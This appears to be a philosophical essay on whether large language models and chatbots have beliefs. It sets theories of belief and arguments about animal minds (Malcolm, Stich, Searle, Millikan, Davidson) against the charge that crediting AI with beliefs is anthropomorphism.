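# Is Belief Only Human? Traditionalist Accounts of Belief and the Charge of Anthropomorphism against AI

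## What a belief is, and the dispute over whether machines have any

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Murray Shanahan (2024) imagines one colleague saying to another, about ChatGPT, "It thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of." The remark is ordinary and easy to understand, but philosophers disagree about whether it can be literally true. Some hold that beliefs are distinctively human mental states, so the speaker has made the mistake usually called anthropomorphism, crediting a machine with something only people have. Others hold that a thing has beliefs if ascribing beliefs to it (saying that it has them) best explains what it does, and they see no reason why a machine could not qualify.

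The fact that people talk this way does not settle whether machines have beliefs. People also say "My phone thinks we're in the car park", an example from *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), and nobody who says it goes on to treat the phone as a thinker. To know what would make the remark about ChatGPT literally true, we need to know what "thinks" ascribes and what "it" refers to.

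### What "thinks" ascribes

"Thinks" here means "believes". Eric Schwitzgebel, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), explains belief as the attitude people have, roughly, whenever they take something to be the case. In ordinary English, "I believe that…" often signals either a faith-like conviction or a lack of certainty, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Philosophers use the word without implying either. In this sense, people believe that they have heads and that there is a mug on the desk, and they go on believing these things while thinking about something else.

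Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Reports of propositional attitudes have the form "S believes (or hopes, or doubts) that P". People can have different attitudes to the same proposition. One reader may believe that you wrote the paper, another may hope that you did, and a third may doubt it.

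Belief also differs from knowledge, and Shanahan's example contains both. In the full remark, ChatGPT *knows* that you are a computer scientist but *thinks* that you wrote the paper. Someone can know that you are a computer scientist only if you are one, but they can believe that you wrote a paper even if you didn't. This is why knowledge is called factive and belief non-factive.

A false belief is a mistake, and this separates belief from desire. If you want to have written a paper and did not, you may be disappointed, but you have not got anything wrong. Some philosophers, whom Schwitzgebel calls normativists, hold that a state is a belief only if it is in some way defective when it is false. It is harder to show that a chatbot was wrong about something than to find a false sentence in its output, because being wrong requires a state that should have matched the facts and did not.

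### Three theories of what believing consists in

Suppose that a colleague, Ana, believes you wrote the paper. Philosophers have given three main accounts of what makes this so.

Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that plays the right role. Ana's mind contains an item with the content *you wrote the paper*. She calls it up when someone asks who the author is, combines it with her other beliefs, and relies on it when she wants to talk to the author and walks to your office. The role matters as much as the content, since Ana could have a representation with the same content while only imagining that you wrote the paper. Representationalists disagree about what the item is like. Jerry Fodor took it to be a sentence in an innate "language of thought", others think it is more like a map, and Fred Dretske started from inner states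 whose function is to track features of the surroundings. Schwitzgebel thinks most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of the representationalist view.

According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as if it were so. If Ana believes you wrote the paper, she would say yes if asked whether you did, be surprised to see another name on the title page, and plan on the assumption that you can explain the second theorem. An old objection is that no fixed set of actions goes with a belief. If Ana dislikes you, or wants to keep the authorship quiet, she will do none of the expected things but still believe you wrote it. Many dispositionalists have replied that how a belief shows itself depends on the person's other beliefs and desires, and that private reactions also count, such as feeling surprise or silently drawing a conclusion. If feelings are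 part of believing, a machine without conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make this point about Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism.

Interpretationism also focuses on behaviour but adds an interpreter. Its best-known form comes from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. If Ana trips on the stairs, we can use physics to predict where she will land (the physical stance). If she runs up them, we can use our knowledge of what hearts are for to predict that her pulse will rise (the design stance). To predict that she will knock on your door with a question about the second theorem, we treat her as a rational agent who believes that you wrote the paper and wants to understand it (the intentional stance). Interpretationists hold that Ana has this belief if such an interpretation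 captures a pattern in her behaviour, and that having the belief requires nothing more. Dennett accepted that, on this view, a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would have beliefs. He and Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, also accepted that two incompatible interpretations may fit equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is right.

All three theories agree about Ana, but they disagree about stranger cases. Schwitzgebel imagines Rudolfo, an alien who arrives by spacecraft, becomes an American tax lawyer and follows football. Even though nobody has examined Rudolfo's insides, a dispositionalist or an interpretationist can say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A strict representationalist can't say whether he does until someone has examined them.

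The difficulty with ChatGPT is nearly the reverse, since its engineers can read every number inside it but its behaviour only partly resembles a person's. For a representationalist, the remark about the paper is true if something in ChatGPT represents you as the author and plays the role that Ana's representation plays in her. A dispositionalist asks whether ChatGPT names you in answer to differently worded questions and also draws conclusions from your authorship, for instance about which field you work in. An interpretationist asks whether treating ChatGPT as believing that you are the author makes its replies easier to predict than any other way of describing it. A system could pass one of these tests and fail another.

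### What "it" refers to

At the core of ChatGPT is a large language model (LLM), a trained network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next. In symbols, it computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the model is given "To be or not to" and might assign the highest probability to "be". To make this prediction, the network turns every token into a long list of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer, each time mixing in information from earlier tokens. The last list yields the prediction.

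Developers train the network in two stages. In pretraining, they use a very large body of text to adjust its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, so that its predictions improve. The result, called a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training adjusts the weights again, using example conversations and responses that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. For mathematics and code, developers also reward correct answers. The network still returns probabilities for the next token, but they now favour the replies of a cooperative conversation partner. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, observe that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, only to find plausible continuations, and that post-training adds other rewards.

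A bare model is the LLM by itself, whether or not it has been through post-training. A *base* model is one that has not. Shanahan stresses that a bare model does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger program. The simplest chatbot needs two loops. An inner loop picks a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. An outer loop alternates between the user's messages and these replies. The model and the loops together form an LLM-based system, which is something that behaves. People use "LLM" for both the model and the system, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred experts, distinguishes them. It classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

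The difference can determine whether a theory of belief has anything to apply to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a set of characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each character consists of an LLM, GPT-3.5, and a file in which a program records the character's observations in English. The program feeds important entries back to the LLM, which writes a plan for the next day. One character, whose starting description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, went round the whole town inviting people and asking what they would like to do at the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, according to nearly every theory of belief, such a character has beliefs. The sentences in the file have content and help cause the character's actions, which should satisfy a representationalist. The character is also disposed to act as if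 those sentences were true, and its many conversations would be hard to explain without mentioning the party.

The argument is strong for systems of this kind, but it depends heavily on their design. The programmers gave each character a file meant to serve as memory, so it is not very surprising that the file does so. Without it, GPT-3.5 has no record of the previous day or of a party to plan. A conclusion about the Smallville characters therefore does not carry over to GPT-3.5 on its own, or to a chatbot that stores nothing between conversations.

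Goldstein and Levinstein accordingly take questions about inner representation to be primarily about the LLM, and questions about dispositions to act to be about the chatbot. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers proposes a narrower candidate for "it", a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a single conversation rather than the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. He ascribes only "quasi-beliefs" to this entity. On his proposal, the entity that thinks you wrote the paper may exist only in the conversation where the error came up, and a new conversation with the same model may involve an entity that doesn't make that mistake.

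### Vogt's two answers

In the lecture slides *AI and Mental States*, the philosopher Katja Vogt (2025) contrasts two positions on whether AIs have beliefs. Traditionalism is the view that beliefs are mental or psychological states that are distinctively human, so AIs have none. Ascriptionism is the view that something has beliefs if ascribing them to it best explains its behaviour. Vogt's ascriptionist answers the worry that an AI has no mind with "Forget about the mind!" and concludes that AIs do have beliefs.

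This is a classification for teaching. Vogt made the slides for AI in Context, a team-taught course for students from several disciplines, which ValuesLab's *Student Research Fellowship* page lists among its classes. The students first vote on whether cats have beliefs. Later they vote on AIs, choosing between the two positions. Traditionalism in this sense is not a school that philosophers belong to, and a philosopher who doubts that chatbots have beliefs need not accept the label.

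These two positions are not the only options. Vogt counts dispositionalism and interpretationism as forms of ascriptionism but leaves out representationalism, the theory that most philosophers of mind lean towards. A representationalist might look inside a given model, fail to find the right sort of representation and conclude that it has no beliefs, without supposing that belief is distinctively human. The ascriptionist's "yes" is also less automatic than the slides suggest, because it depends on whether ascribing beliefs is the best explanation of what AI systems do, which is partly an empirical matter. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that such ascriptions predict the behaviour of highly capable LLMs well and that of early ones less reliably, but leaves the philosophical question open.

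Vogt also mentions a third option, "moderate ascriptionism", for people who find something right in ascriptionism but do not want to disregard the mind. The example is a 2021 paper by Beba Cibralic and James Mattingly, who propose a minimal notion of representation that could apply to AI. Their concern is responsibility. The people who build an AI system are responsible for its overall design but cannot predict each output, so nobody seems to be responsible for some of what it does unless the AI is. Vogt is wary of this step, because the AI may merely cause the output without anyone being responsible for it, and because wanting someone to blame is a poor reason to hold the AI responsible.

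The wording of the second ballot shows most clearly what the traditionalist means by "distinctively human". In it, Vogt ties beliefs to "complex attitudes and skills", and names sincerity and insincerity, assertion and lying. Someone who believes that you wrote the paper can say so, keep quiet, or deny it. In *Do AIs have beliefs?*, an earlier version of the slides, Vogt (2024) takes this connection from Bernard Williams, who held that belief aims at truth and that a machine unable to be insincere could have only a lesser kind of belief.

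Both sets of slides present Shanahan as a present-day traditionalist, citing "Talking About Large Language Models" (2022; journal version 2024), the paper with the example of the phone in the car park. The attribution is doubtful. The paper warns against anthropomorphism and denies that a simple chatbot has beliefs "properly speaking", but it leaves open that some system based on an LLM might one day deserve the word. In a later note, Shanahan also insists that the argument was about when the word "belief" is appropriate and took no metaphysical position on what belief is, whereas traditionalism, as Vogt defines it, does take such a position.

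## What it could mean that belief is distinctively human

Vogt's students vote on the case of a hunting cat. It walks noiselessly, and someone watching would say that it believes there is a mouse over there and intends to catch it. A student who denies that the cat has this belief, on the grounds that belief is "distinctive of human minds", may be relying on any of three claims, which have different consequences for AI.

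The species claim is that only members of our species can believe anything. If it is true, no AI system has beliefs or ever will, whatever it can do, because none will ever be human.

The capacity claim is that believing requires some ability that only humans currently have. Vogt's second ballot, which mentions sincerity, assertion and lying, fits this reading best. The implications for AI depend on which ability is required. If it is language, some AI systems may already have it, and if it is the ability to lie, researchers would need to find out whether a chatbot can lie. Either way, the answer could differ between AI systems.

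The paradigm claim is about the word "believes", which people learn to use when they talk about one another and extend when they apply it to a cat or a chatbot. An extended use may be literally true or a figure of speech, so the paradigm claim alone doesn't settle whether AI has beliefs. It does mean that anyone who extends the word should be able to say how much of the human pattern carries over. Shanahan's argument about language models starts from a claim of this kind. In *‘Belief’ and Belief*, Marcus describes uses of the word ranging from the conscious, rational state that partly constitutes knowledge to the purely fanciful mental states of toasters and alarm clocks.

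With language as the required capacity, the three claims give these verdicts:

| Case | Species claim | Capacity claim | Paradigm claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cat hunting a mouse, or a dog barking up the wrong tree | No beliefs | No beliefs | Extended use, long familiar |
| An infant reaching for a bottle | May have beliefs | No beliefs yet | Extended use, but the infant will grow into the paradigm |
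| Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer | No beliefs | May have beliefs | Almost the paradigm, apart from where he comes from |
| A chatbot | No beliefs | Depends on whether it has language in the relevant sense | Extended use, recent and disputed |

### Rudolfo and the species claim

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schwitzgebel imagines Rudolfo, an alien who arrives by spacecraft and settles in so well that nobody can tell him from a native. Rudolfo seems to believe that US income tax returns are normally due on April 15. Suppose that one year he files a client's return a day late and explains that he thought the deadline was the 16th. The client will say that Rudolfo had a false belief about the date. According to the species claim, Rudolfo had no beliefs at all, so he was not mistaken. If he made up the excuse to hide his laziness, he was not lying about what he believed either.

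A defender of the species claim can accept this without contradiction, but it is strange. If nobody had seen the spacecraft, Rudolfo's colleagues would have credited him with beliefs for years and correctly predicted everything he did. On learning where he was born, they would have to say that he had never believed anything, although they would still predict his behaviour in the same way and have the same reasons to trust his advice or check it.

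The defender might say that Rudolfo has a "schmelief" instead of a belief, and that it does for him everything a belief does for us. That would avoid the strangeness, but only by turning the species claim into a rule about which word to use. People who want to know whether ChatGPT has beliefs would then ask whether it has schmeliefs, and the rule wouldn't help them find out.

A better defence appeals to Rudolfo's internal makeup. Curry (2023) describes a long dispute over whether belief is "deep" or "superficial". Dispositionalists such as Schwitzgebel take the superficial view. Someone who thinks that belief goes deeper can deny that Rudolfo has beliefs if his internal makeup turns out to be wrong. But this reason concerns his makeup rather than his species, since another alien might have the right makeup and a human being might conceivably lack it.

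Many philosophers of mind would reject the species claim regardless of Rudolfo's case, because they are functionalists. They hold that a state is a belief, or a pain, because of what typically causes it and what it causes in turn. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a hard drive, which can be plastic or steel and use magnetic tape or lasers, as long as it stores and returns data in the right way. On this view, a Martian with quite different insides from ours could be in pain, and Rudolfo could believe that the return is due on the 15th.

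Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher and former student of Wittgenstein's, comes closest in the literature to the species claim. He once argued that it makes no sense to ascribe thought to something, such as a talking tree, that has neither the human form nor anything like it. Houlgate (2024), revisiting a 1968 reply to Malcolm, agrees that the tree does not think, but for a different reason. The tree can't point at things or fetch them, because nothing it does is either intentional or unintentional. Houlgate rejects the view that only creatures of human form can act intentionally, using the examples of dogs and of imagined lobster-like aliens who remark that humans look good to eat. Houlgate leaves it to the reader to decide whether a robot run by AI could make a mistake or do something unintentionally.

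Being human is not enough for having beliefs, since a human embryo is as much a member of the species as an infant, and nobody thinks an embryo believes anything. Infants may seem to support the species claim, because it allows them to have beliefs even though they have no language. But whatever an infant has that an embryo lacks must be some ability or inner organisation. Once we know what it is, we can ask whether a cat or a machine has it too.

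### Capacities that only humans have so far

Most philosophers who deny beliefs to animals rely on the capacity claim. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies sets out the two premises of the usual argument: anything that has propositional attitudes has language, and animals don't have language. The first is a claim about what believing requires, and Davidson's defence of it is the best known. The second is an observation about the creatures biologists have studied so far, and a newly studied creature could prove it false. Together, the premises imply that only humans have beliefs if nothing other than humans and animals has language.

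In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock (2000) calls defenders of the first premise "lingualists". He argues for a position between theirs and the view that animal thoughts differ from ours only in degree. On this middle position, which he attributes to common sense and to Wittgenstein, animals can have simple thoughts.

Roger Fellows, a lingualist, argues in *Animal Belief* (2000) that a believer must be able to distinguish true beliefs from false ones, and a change in its beliefs from a change in the world, and that it can do neither without language. On his view, Mary can literally believe, rightly or wrongly, that there is a bone on the lawn, but her dog Fido cannot. When Fido rushes up to a piece of bone-shaped plastic, the best explanation may be that he believed it was a bone, but Fellows thinks this only shows that it is useful to treat him *as if* he had beliefs. An ascriptionist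 would say that the explanation's usefulness makes it true.

Infants pose a harder problem for the lingualist than dogs do. It is fairly easy to accept that a dog has no beliefs, but the premise that belief requires language implies that a ten-month-old has none either. A lingualist can reply that the infant will learn to speak. Descartes made a similar exception, observing that animals, unlike infants, never grow up enough to show any certain sign of thought. But the child does not have beliefs now just because it will have them in a year. To say that infants already have beliefs, the lingualist must require something less than language, and some animals may meet that requirement too.

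A child also acquires the capacity gradually. In an example that Robert Stalnaker developed from one of Dennett's, a small child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" without really understanding it, and comes to understand it over the years. Stalnaker thinks that at some stage it is best to say that the child half believes it. The child can then rule out some but not all of the possibilities in which Daddy is not a doctor. If that is right, "no beliefs yet" in the table is too simple, and a machine could also have part of the relevant capacity.

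The language premise awkwardly excludes cats, which many people would like to count as believers, but leaves open the case of chatbots, about which they are less sure. Vogt notes in passing that AIs can answer questions in sentences and cats cannot. A traditionalist who excludes animals because they lack language must therefore either show that a chatbot's sentences do not amount to having language, or name some further ability that it lacks. Davidson's idea that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false and Williams's idea that a believer must be able to be insincere could each supply such an ability.

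### Malcolm's dog

The paradigm claim leaves open how much of the human pattern carries over to other creatures. Malcolm gave a careful answer for animals in "Thoughtless Brutes" (1972), using a story that Davidson later repeated in order to dispute Malcolm's conclusion. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak tree, but the cat swerves at the last moment and goes up a maple instead. The dog misses the swerve, puts its paws on the trunk of the oak and barks up into the branches. People watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

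Malcolm held that they would be right, but that they should not add that the dog *has the thought* that the cat is up there. In *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human*, Österman explains that, on this distinction, having a thought involves framing a proposition, while thinking that something is so does not. People think that something is so in this undemanding sense most of the time. Someone who reaches for the light switch on entering a dark room thinks that the switch is there, even if they have had no thought about switches.

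Malcolm used the distinction against Descartes, who held that animals have no thought because they have no speech. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, Descartes seems to have meant thoughts that occur to someone, the kind a person might put into words. Malcolm could agree that animals have no such thoughts and still say that the dog thinks the cat is up the tree.

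In later essays Malcolm said the same about a cat watching a mouse hole. It is natural to say the cat believes a mouse may come out, and this only places its behaviour within the larger pattern of how cats go after mice. An infant reaches for the bottle it has been fed from, and pushes it away if the contents taste of chalk water. We can say the infant believed there was milk in the bottle, but in Malcolm's words the belief is "nothing other than this behaviour in these circumstances". Unlike the cat's behaviour, the infant's reaching will gradually develop into words and sentences.

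Alasdair MacIntyre took Malcolm to be granting that the dog has a belief, and asked whether the belief causes the barking or gives the dog a reason for it. Österman thinks this misses the point. If saying what the dog thinks is simply a way of describing what it is doing, there is no separate state behind the behaviour to cause it. Österman adds that this is not behaviourism, since Malcolm does not reduce the mental to bodily movement, and words like "nervously" and "intelligently" already describe what we see.

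Malcolm's distinction answers one bad argument, that the dog cannot think the cat is in the oak because it cannot say so to itself. It is less clear that his positive account is sufficient. The dog barks at an oak with no cat in it, and the natural explanation is that it thought the cat had gone up there. This sounds like an explanation of the barking, and a redescription of the barking cannot explain it. Malcolm could reply that the explanation lies in what happened earlier, when the dog chased the cat and missed its swerve. But something has to connect the missed swerve with the barking several seconds later, and most philosophers would call it a belief.

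Unlike Malcolm's cat, a chatbot writes the kind of sentence that people use to report a thought, but it does none of the stalking and reaching that make it natural to say that the cat and the infant believe something. The Smallville character who went round the town inviting guests to a party is closer to the cat and the infant. People who think that a chatbot must have beliefs if a cat does therefore overlook that Malcolm ascribed a belief to the cat because of what it did.

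### Stich on what the dog believes

Even if the dog believes something, it may be impossible to say what. Stich (1979) presents this as a dilemma in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*. His example is another dog, Fido, who has watched his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and is now pawing at the spot.

The case that Fido has beliefs is that we explain his pawing the same way we explain a man's walking to the refrigerator. The man wants a beer and saw his wife put some in there, just as Fido wants the bone and saw where it went. In each case, perception produces a belief, which combines with a desire to produce the action. It would be odd if this kind of explanation were right for humans and wrong for higher animals, given how closely related they are and how similarly they behave.

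The case against attributing beliefs to Fido starts with the word "bone". Fido does not know where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale, and he could not tell a real bone from a plastic one coated in suitably flavoured soy protein. Nobody could explain the difference to him. We would not say that a human this incurably ignorant had beliefs about bones, so we should not say it of Fido. The same goes for "meaty", "buried" and "yard". But if we cannot say what Fido believes, it is hard to see how we can explain his behaviour by his beliefs.

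David Armstrong had tried to avoid this problem by arguing that when we say a dog believes his master is at the door, we use our own words to pick out the man and the door, without claiming that the dog thinks of them as we do. He thought psychologists might one day discover the dog's own concepts. Stich replies that this would not help. Years of research might reveal exactly which combination of shapes, textures and surface molecules sets off Fido's bone-recognising behaviour. But "Fido believes that there is an object in front of him with properties P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ" is an even worse report than "Fido believes that there is a bone in front of him", because believing it requires some knowledge of geometry and organic chemistry. Stich thinks we can say what someone believes only if they share a large part of our own network of beliefs on the subject, which Fido does not, however much we learn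 about him.

Stich thinks that the question of whether animals have beliefs has no answer, and ends by paraphrasing a young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." In everyday use, "belief" covers states that interact in a certain way with perception and desire and whose content we can put into words. Human beliefs ordinarily have both features. Fido the dog has states with the first feature but not the second, and the concept does not determine which matters more. If we stop requiring that we can state the content, we have to accept beliefs that we cannot call true or false, but if we keep the requirement, we have to deny beliefs to a future scientist whose theories are too remote from ours to translate.

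One reply is that Stich sets the standard for sharing a concept too high. Someone who has never studied chemistry can believe that boron is an element while knowing almost nothing else about boron. Philosophers who make this point against a similar argument of Davidson's add that a dog knows a good deal about trees, including how they smell and which ones other dogs have marked. An English report of the dog's belief can only be approximate, but if content depends on the whole network of someone's beliefs, reports of other people's beliefs are approximate too. An approximate report may still be good enough to show that Malcolm's dog is wrong about where the cat went, whatever its concept of an oak may be.

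Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, question the assumption that we must know what an animal believes before we can tell that it believes anything. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they smell oleic acid. Once we know that an ant has registered the smell, we can predict what it will do more or less exactly without mentioning beliefs. The piping plover, a shorebird, lures predators away from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing. It can learn that a particular person is harmless, but once it has classed someone as a predator near the nest, it has only this one response.

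A belief, by contrast, can lead to different responses. If Harry believes that the sun is shining, he will go to the beach if he wants a tan and stay at home if he is worried about skin cancer. Starzak and Newen therefore propose that a state is belief-like to the extent that it is not tied to any particular behaviour and can combine with other information and with different desires. Observers can find evidence of this flexibility by studying an animal's behaviour on many occasions, even if they can't say exactly what it believes on any one of them. In the published version (2022), Starzak and Newen also object that the argument from content over-intellectualises human belief and so sets too high a standard for animals.

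This seems right about what observers can know, and it accommodates Stich's "little bit" by letting belief come in degrees. Stich's two features are also useful for thinking about machines, which the paper mentions briefly when it allows that automata might have belief-like states. Fido's state clearly has the role of a belief, but its content is in doubt. A chatbot can produce the sentences about skeletal anatomy that Fido's critics wanted from him, so its supposed beliefs are easy to put into words. But it lacks Fido's sense of smell and his appetite, so it is unclear whether anything in it has the role of a belief.

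### "Only humans" and "no machines"

Someone can think that cats have beliefs and still deny that AI systems do. John Searle, a well-known philosophical critic of machine understanding, held this view. In *Animal Minds*, Searle (2010) says that many species have consciousness, thought processes and intentionality, which is the mind's capacity to be about things. On Searle's account, a belief is a conscious state, or at least one whose nature we know from experience, and it is produced by low-level processes in the brain. Searle thinks we credit animals with such states partly because they have eyes, ears and skin like ours, which we assume work in similar ways, and partly because we cannot otherwise make sense of their behavior, such as when a dog keeps barking up a tree long after the cat is out of sight.

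The argument against machines comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*. Searle imagines being locked in a room with a set of rules, written in English, for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, Searle passes back answers that a native speaker might have given, without understanding a word of either. In numbered steps, Searle's argument is:

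1. Computer programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. Their states are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their shape is not the same as having contents, and is not enough for having them.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for having a mind.

No premise depends on anything distinctively human. Searle states the second premise for human minds, but it is equally true of a cat's mind if the cat believes that there is a mouse over there. The conclusion also doesn't rule out all machines. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) calls human beings machines of a special biological kind, and allows that someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. Searle says that such a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's,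 and that its designers could not supply these just by writing a program.

The main objection is that Searle is only one component of the system in the room, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although no single neuron does. Searle replied that the person could memorise all the rules and work outdoors. The person would then be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese. Critics answered that the rules might then support a second set of mental states in the same head, inaccessible to the person following them. That is hard to believe, but Searle needs to show that it is impossible. The thought experiment makes the third premise vivid, but people who doubt that premise have good reason to remain unconvinced.

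Searle also has difficulty justifying his view that animals have beliefs. A cat's brain is not exactly like ours, so he needs a way to tell whether it is similar enough to produce beliefs. The cat's behaviour cannot settle this, because Searle accepts behaviour as evidence only if a relevantly similar physiology produces it, and we don't yet know whether the cat's physiology is relevantly similar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that on this theory nobody could ever know whether animals have beliefs. It also casts doubt on Searle's account of why we attribute experiences to animals, since people readily suppose that birds can hear although they see nothing on a bird's head that looks like an ear. If behaviour is good evidence in birds and cats, Searle needs to explain why it is not evidence in a machine.

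Ruth Millikan's theory gives a different reason to doubt that machines have mental content. On her view, what a state represents depends on its proper function, or what it is for, which is determined by a history of evolution or learning. Dretske held a similar view and illustrated it with marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets line up with the Earth's magnetic field and, in the northern hemisphere, guide the bacteria into deeper water, away from oxygen, which is toxic to them. The magnets can represent the direction of safety because their function is to guide the bacteria there. Dretske did not think that the bacteria have beliefs. He thought belief requires many such systems working together, partly acquired through learning and ready to guide behaviour. A cat plausibly meets this condition. Dretske regarded disagreement over exactly how much is required as a dispute about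 terminology.

Functionalists and Millikan disagree about copies, because two states with the same causes and effects could still differ in proper function if the individuals had different histories. On Millikan's theory, a machine whose inner states worked just like the cat's might therefore lack the cat's beliefs. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact replica of a man, with no history. If Rudolfo had come into existence this way this morning, he would prepare the same tax returns this afternoon, but Millikan's theory would imply that he had no beliefs about them. This is nearly as strange as what the species claim implied about him. The Rudolfo who came by spacecraft would probably have beliefs on Millikan's theory, since he presumably evolved somewhere and has certainly learned a lot of tax law.

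But language models have histories too. If learning can give an animal's inner states a function, training might do the same for a network's. Someone who uses Millikan's theory against LLMs has to argue that training is the wrong sort of history, or that it gives the model's states some function other than keeping track of the facts. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that pretraining rewards plausible continuations and not truth as such, which supports the second argument for base models. That argument is weaker for models that developers have also trained to give correct answers.

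## Davidson's argument that belief needs language and the concept of belief

Donald Davidson agreed that it is easy to credit Malcolm's dog with a belief when it barks up the wrong tree. But "Thought and Talk" (Davidson 1975) also mentions a weaker, opposing intuition that ascribing beliefs and intentions to dogs smacks of anthropomorphism. Davidson sided with the weaker intuition and looked for an argument to support it. The best-known version of that argument, in "Rational Animals" (Davidson 1982), concludes that only creatures with language can think, where "thinking" covers belief, desire, hope and all other propositional attitudes.

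Davidson argued that a thinker needs language in general, meaning the ability to express many thoughts and to interpret what others say. He did not hold that thinking is silent speech, or that people cannot think what they cannot say. His argument isn't about humans in particular. He did believe that only humans have language, but he said so in a footnote, not as part of the argument.

### From believing to having the concept of belief

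Davidson admits that the reasoning is open to challenge at several points, and keeps the word "argument" in quotation marks. In numbered steps, it is:

1. Anything that has a propositional attitude has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So anything that has a propositional attitude has language.
5. Animals other than humans do not have language.
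6. So they have no beliefs, and no other propositional attitudes.

Few people dispute step 1. Someone who hopes that the cat went up the oak must already believe a good deal about cats and trees. Davidson also points out that the oak is the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree, but nothing the dog does could show which it believes. And, much as Stich found with Fido and bones, we have no idea how to tell whether a dog has the general beliefs that would make its belief one about a tree. Davidson concedes that these points suggest only that there can't be *much* thought without language. To show that there can't be any, he needs steps 2 and 3.

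An ascriptionist will object that we explain and predict what dogs do by ascribing beliefs to them. Davidson agrees, and adds that we often have no better method, but he argues that a useful ascription can still be false. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain a missile's path than to say that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. That person would have some justification for saying so but would be wrong, because the desire belonged to the people who built the missile. Davidson grants that dogs behave much more like us than missiles do, and he still has to show that ascriptions of belief to dogs are false.

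For step 2, Davidson imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding no coin. He is surprised only if he notices the contrast between what he believed and what he now finds, and so comes to believe that his earlier belief was false. Simply ceasing to believe in the coin would not be enough. Surprise therefore involves a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief. Davidson then claims that anyone with the large stock of beliefs that any single belief requires must be open to some surprises of this kind.

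The example gives good reason to think that surprise, understood this way, requires the concept of belief, but much less reason to think that believing requires a capacity for surprise. Davidson himself distinguishes losing a belief from noticing that it was false, and some creatures might only ever lose beliefs without noticing that they were false. Suppose that Fido digs where he saw his master bury the bone, finds only earth, and goes off to sniff along the fence. He no longer acts as if the bone were there. Even if he never reflects that he was wrong, it isn't obvious why he could not have believed the bone was there.

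The philosopher Donald Weiss described a creature that seems to reflect without having language. Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet, hatches alone on Earth and never meets anyone, though people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal and finds that he still can't hammer it out. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson objects to some of the words Weiss uses to describe this, but accepts that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and thinks about them. To deny that Arthur has beliefs, Davidson must therefore deny that a creature that has never communicated with anyone can be surprised, and that denial depends on step 3.

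### Triangulation

A belief can be true or false, so anyone who has the concept of belief understands that they may be wrong about the world. Davidson thinks that a creature can lack this understanding and still tell colours apart, learn where to find food and react to new things as it did to similar old ones. Conversation, however, does show this understanding. If Ana says that the party is on Friday and you say that it is on Saturday, you disagree only because you are talking about the same party and each of you takes the other to be talking about it.

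At most, this shows that language is sufficient for having the concept of belief, but step 3 requires it to be necessary. Davidson admits that he does not know how to prove this and offers an analogy instead. A person bolted to the ground could see which direction an object was in but not work out how far away it was. Someone free to move can sight the object from two places and calculate its distance from the two angles and the length of the baseline between those places. Davidson suggests that we get the idea of how things really are in a similar way, by having another person's view of them as well as our own, with language as the baseline connecting the two.

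Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, replies that one person could supply both views. Suppose you see what looks like a man standing on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, you see only a small withered tree. Men do not turn into trees, so you have good reason to conclude, without anyone's help, that your earlier belief was false. Ludwig accepts that a creature could change its mind this way without the concept of belief. But a solitary creature that did have the concept would have plenty of use for it. Davidson's analogy supports Ludwig, since one surveyor can walk from one end of the baseline to the other.

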